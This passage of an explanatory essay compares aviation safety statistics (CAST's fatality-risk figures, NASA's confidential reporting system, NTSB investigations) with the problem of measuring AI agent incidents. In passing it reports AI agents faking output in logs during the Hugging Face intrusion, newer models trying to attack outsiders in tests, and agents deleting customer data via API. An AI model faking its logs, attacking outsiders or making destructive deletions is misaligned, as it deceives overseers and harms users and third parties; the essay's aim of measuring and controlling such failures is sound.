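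The 83% figure measures fatality risk, while the original target, which it appears to beat, was for the rate of fatal accidents. A crash that kills two of the hundred people on board counts as one fatal accident, just as a crash that kills everyone does, but it adds much less to the risk of dying on a flight. The dates also vary. According to *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, CAST reported the 83% figure by 2007.

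Sources disagree more about the cause of the fall. SKYbrary credits the safety measures that CAST chose. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, a reference page that cites the FAA, credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". In the ALPA article, Marion Blakey, then head of the FAA, credited safety professionals "acting as a team".

The second explanation is the most convincing, because some causes cannot be separated. CAST's plan included devices that warn a crew about terrain ahead, and the FAA made such devices compulsory for airliners in the same period. A fall in terrain accidents could therefore be credited to CAST, to the regulation or to the engineers who designed the devices.

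Chance could also have helped. The commission set its target after a very bad year, and such years tend to be followed by better ones anyway. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a single crash can change the figures. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. An 83% fall over ten years is too large to be only luck, but it measures what the whole industry achieved, and nobody can say with confidence how large the fall would have been without CAST.

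A better test follows each measure separately. If terrain warnings became less frequent on routes where airlines had changed their procedures, and stayed the same elsewhere, the procedures would be the likely cause. Aviation can now do this through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, in which airlines voluntarily pool safety data. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), described the programme as covering operators with 99% of US air carriers' commercial operations, and as working with CAST to measure whether its safety measures are effective. The programme started in 2007, too late to settle what caused the earlier fall.

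CAST has since shifted from studying past accidents to finding risks before anyone dies, partly because its success has left few accidents to study. It relies increasingly on records of events that did no harm.

### Why NASA does not treat its reports as a rate

The best-known collection of such events is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in confidential accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes the names. The FAA pays for the system and normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. Because NASA is not a regulator, people can admit mistakes to it that they might hide from the FAA.

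The same arrangement makes the report totals an unreliable measure of how often events happen. People have more reason to report an event if they fear a penalty, and some groups know the reporting system better than others. Suppose that controllers get software that flags every airliner straying from its assigned altitude. Pilots become more careful, and deviations fall from 10,000 a year to 8,000. But the pilots who still stray know they were seen, so the share of deviations they report rises from 5% to 10%. The number of reports then grows from 500 to 800, even though there are fewer deviations.

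NASA can still learn from 800 reports. If they describe separate events, at least 800 events happened. More usefully, its analysts look in them for particular hazards, such as a chart that several crews have misread, and alert whoever can correct the problem. One good report is enough to prompt an alert, so the total hardly matters for this purpose.

### What aviation has that agents lack

Aviation can measure trends because it has other sources of data, the simplest of which is a count of flights. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported 85 very close passes between helicopters and airliners there from October 2021 to December 2024. Commercial aircraft made about 944,000 take-offs and landings in that period, so the rate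 was roughly one in 11,000. Anyone with access to the data could have calculated this before the collision, so having a rate does not guarantee that people will act on it.

Agent incident counts lack a denominator, and it is not clear what it should be. Flights are reasonably similar to one another, but a "run" can mean sorting one email or working on a company's code for three days. IBM's average of 54 incidents per organisation could be alarming or excellent, depending on whether the organisation's agents did a thousand tasks or ten million.

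The law also requires airliners to carry recorders. These survive most crashes, and pilots cannot type false readings into them. The equivalent for agents is a log, which may expire or, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, contain output that the agents faked. A company could copy its logs to a place the agent cannot reach, but nothing yet requires most companies to do so.

The NTSB investigates aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines, and US law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. The NTSB is only an observer at CAST, so the members who choose safety measures do not also decide what caused the accidents. Ezell and colleagues note that AI developers have the fullest data about their own systems but poor incentives to share what they find, and may not use the best methods for analysing causes. Outsiders studied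 the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI chose to let them. Some jurisdictions now require companies to report incidents, but these rules do not by themselves create an investigator with the right to demand the logs.

Finally, AI agents change faster than aircraft. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a safety measure based on one accident still applies to similar aircraft many years later, and it makes sense to look for results over ten years. PocketOS's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. Later that year, Järviniemi and colleagues tested three newer Opus models, which differed widely in how often they tried to attack outsiders. If a company tightens its permissions in May and changes its model in June, a fall in incidents by August could come from either change.

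Safety controls are easier to test on AI agents than on aircraft. Engineers can rerun an agent's failure with and without a control, but they can't repeatedly crash airliners to test a warning device. Companies could also experiment on live services. Railway, for instance, could require text-message confirmation for API deletions from a random half of its customers, then compare how often each half reverses a deletion within the 48-hour delay. If each half made 100,000 deletions, and one half reversed 100 while the other reversed 50, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The delay would still protect customers who didn't have the extra step.

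Because the two groups would use the same mix of models over the same months, a new model could not explain the difference between them. Railway would have to repeat the comparison as agents change, since the result might not hold for the next generation. Railway would also learn little about a fault in its own systems that wiped every customer's volumes, because both groups would lose their data.
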